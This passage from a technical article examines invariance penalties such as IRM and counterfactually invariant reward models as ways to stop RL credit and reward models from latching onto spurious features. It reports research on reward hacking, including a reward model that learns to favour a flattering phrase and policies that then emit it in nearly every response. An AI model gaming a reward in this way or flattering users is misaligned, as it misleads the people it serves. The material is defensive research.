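$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

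The condition requires a single final layer to be the best one in every environment. This is hard to optimise directly, so the practical version fixes the final layer at the number 1 and penalises any environment in which a different number would do better:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The mixture's fit, $3 + 4B$, has a gradient of −8 under the first policy, where a larger multiple of the fit would predict better, and +8 under the second, where a smaller multiple would. The squared gradients sum to 128. For $10K$, both gradients are zero.

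If the model does not receive the key, the only predictions from the bell with zero penalty are the constants 5 and 0. The constant 5 raises the total squared error over the two policies only from 42 to 50, so even a light penalty makes it a better choice than $3 + 4B$. The penalty then removes the bell's credit but cannot give credit to a cause that is missing from the input, so an agent would earn 5 whatever it did. With a final correction like RUDDER's, the agent would again face the original delayed reward.

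### When the comparison adds something

If the model does receive the key, ordinary training gives the bell a coefficient of 0 even with only the first policy's episodes, so the penalty adds nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when some predictor has no error in any environment, ordinary training can find it, given data from enough environments.

The comparison is useful when the model has only an imperfect view of the cause. Suppose it receives the bell and the previous section's metal detector, which is right about the key 80% of the time. Ordinary training on the mixture gives the detector a coefficient of 5.3 and the bell 2.7. Of the four possible sets of inputs, only the detector alone and the empty set give the same prediction under both policies. The detector predicts better than the empty set, and its rule, $2 + 6D$, where $D$ is its reading, gives the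 bell no credit.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a similar problem built from MNIST's handwritten digits. The network had to distinguish digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each image was red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. In training, colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

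| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM was less accurate than ordinary training on the training data. On the test data, it was nearly as accurate as a network trained without colour, while ordinary training did much worse than random guessing.

### Policies as environments

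Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one character suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. For a credit model, each saved version of the policy is the natural choice of environment. The bell accompanies the key more often under some policies than others, but the lock works the same way under all of them.

Comparing policies works only if they differ enough. Suppose the next version of the policy rings the bell in 88% of key episodes and 12% of the others, so the bell's coefficient falls from 8 to 7.6. This difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,000 episodes from each policy. If the next version rang the bell at random, about ten from each would be enough. Once the agent has settled into a habit, later versions of its policy may not differ at all. Splitting one policy's episodes at random doesn't help, since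 both halves follow the same distribution.

Splitting episodes by outcome does harm. With the lock that sticks half the time, the key would be followed by a return of 10 in the successes and 0 in the failures, so the method would reject the real cause.

The policies must also leave the true relationship unchanged, but learning often changes it. In the detector example, both policies took the key half of the time. If the second policy took it 90% of the time, the expected return would be 9.7 instead of 8 after a positive reading, and 6.9 instead of 2 after a negative one. The detector would then fail the test, as the bell does.

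A running prediction like RUDDER's has the same difficulty even when it receives the key itself. Correct credit under the expected-return standard changes with the policy, so a penalty on changes across policies would penalize correct credit. Invariance suits models that predict the return from the whole episode, or that fit a per-step reward determined by the environment alone.

A policy designed to break the correlation is a better source of variety. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, trained such policies in a grid world where the agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In two layouts, the agent usually picked up a key before reaching food, and the model's observations of the food were noisy. The model therefore learned that keys improve health. Episodes from a random policy,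 or from one trained on the environment's reward, very rarely corrected this error.

Volodin and colleagues then rewarded the agent for finding situations that the model predicted badly. The agent learned to use up its key on a chest before eating, and data from these episodes helped the model find the true cause of health more often. Two other designs, which targeted a particular variable or link, did worse because they first had to choose the right one. The experiments used a model of how the environment changes from step to step rather than one that divides up the return, but the same reward could lead an agent to ring the bell without the key. Refitting a credit model on new episodes corrects such an error only when the agent happens to exploit it.

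### How many environments are enough?

Comparing two policies can reveal a single distractor but may miss a pair. Suppose the model cannot see the key but observes the bell and a whistle. Under the first policy, the bell accompanies the key 90% of the time and the whistle is random; under the second, they swap roles. Each event alone fails the test. But the rule $1 + 4(B + W)$, where $W$ marks the whistle, is the best prediction from their sum under both policies, so it passes even though neither event affects the return. A third policy that made both events random would make the rule fail.

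Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this is a general weakness. They studied classification with unlimited data, where some features have a fixed relationship with the label and $d_e$ others have a relationship that varies across environments. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only with more than $d_e$ environments. With fewer, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower error than the right one, so IRM selects it. If a similar rule held for credit models, a model with 100 distractors in its input would need more than 100 suitably different policies.

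The coloured digits are consistent with this because they have one spurious feature and two environments, which meets the required number of environments, although the proof covers only the linear case. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two environments were often enough in practice.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that no number of training environments guarantees success. They constructed a predictor that ignores the varying features where training data are common and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero, and it matches the right predictor on almost all of the training data. In environments far from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is almost always wrong if the correlations reverse there. This is a serious problem for credit, because as the agent trains, its episodes become less like those the model learned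 from.

Related work on policies has similar requirements. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) guarantees the best worst-case result only when the environments are strong enough, and *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) points out that environments with different values of the confounder are not always available.

### An invariance penalty for return decomposition

No published method appears to apply an invariance penalty to return decomposition itself. It would be easy to write down. With one environment $e$ per policy, and $M = \hat G - G$ as the return mismatch, the practical version of IRM becomes

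$$\min_\theta \sum_e \Big[ \mathbb{E}_e[M^2] + 4\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_e[M \hat G]\big)^2 \Big].$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second is large if, under some policy, the model systematically assigns too much or too little reward to the episodes it rates highly. Ren and colleagues' variance penalty, by contrast, compares steps within an episode and does not depend on which policy produced the episode.

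The new term depends only on totals, so it would not correct explaining away. A model that credits the door instead of the key would still satisfy the term.

The closest existing method learns rewards from demonstrations instead of returns. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each expert as an environment, assuming that the experts share a goal but differ in their habits. In a grid world, three groups of experts reached the same corner by different paths, with far more demonstrations of one path than of another. Ordinary training overfitted to these paths, while training with IRM's penalty produced a reward that guided the agent towards the goal along all of them.

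They also ran tests on simulated robots, learning a reward from ten noisy demonstrations per task and then training a new agent on it in a simulator with altered body masses. The table shows true returns, averaged over five runs, for one of the three learning algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty is a standard technique that does not use separate experts.

| Task | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
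|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty did about as well as the invariance penalty, so most of the gain there need not come from invariance. The invariance penalty was clearly better only on Humanoid. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose its strength separately for each task, which they call the method's main limitation. The robot tasks contained no planted distractor, so the results show that the learned rewards still work after a change of simulator, but they don't test whether the method removes a known spurious reward.

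### Reward models that ignore a chosen attribute

Research on language models has gone further, because a designer can often name the spurious attribute in advance. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute, such as length, if changing only that attribute would leave the score unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to user attributes such as ethnicity, and explains that neither standard reward models nor GRPO enforces this invariance.

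Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into groups by the chosen attribute and penalise differences between the groups' scores. If $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $P_m$ the distribution of scores in group $m$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

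where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and MMD measures how much two distributions differ. Equal distributions do not prove that the model ignores the attribute. Wang and colleagues describe them only as a necessary condition. A second version, called conditional, compares the groups separately among preferred and among rejected responses.

To test for flattery, they added the words "Yes, you are right." to the correct response in 80% of pairs and to the incorrect response in the rest. They then trained a language model on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, for 92.7% of prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.8%.

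The unconditional version probably did worse because it penalises even a perfect reward model. In these data, 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it, so scores based on correctness alone must differ between the groups. The conditional version avoids this by comparing correct responses only with other correct responses. Because the prompts already suggest the correct answer, the test measures a habit of wording rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

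The conditional version is not always better. In another test, every positive review in the training data mentioned a certain concept, such as food. Both penalties reduced the resulting bias for all nine concepts, but their effect on accuracy varied. The table shows accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reviews | Ordinary | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
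|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

### Altering the answers

A penalty of this kind requires a list of suspected spurious features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the causes of answer quality. Its method, Crome, has a language model list these causes, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to improve or worsen one at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Because a rewrite may also change the length or style, Crome then attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally.

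This resembles making the agent ring at random, except that a language model determines what counts as a cause and makes the change. The ties also depend on the assumption that what the reward model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones. It could learn to score irrelevant answers equally and still prefer longer answers when they are relevant.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter model that compares answers in pairs. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

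| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's gains are mainly in safety and reasoning. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome was less accurate than RRM on hard chat, at 65.8% against 69.2%. A more direct test of invariance used 23 changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions, and Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so neither model was close to invariant.

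*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's representation into two parts. One part predicts preferences, and adversarial training removes from the other any information that would help predict them.

All of these methods constrain the score of a complete response. If RED then divides that score among the tokens, an opening phrase can still receive +0.3 and later tokens −0.3, even though the final score is the same with or without the phrase. Applying the constraint to the scores of unfinished responses would address this, but it would require a reward model that can score them accurately.
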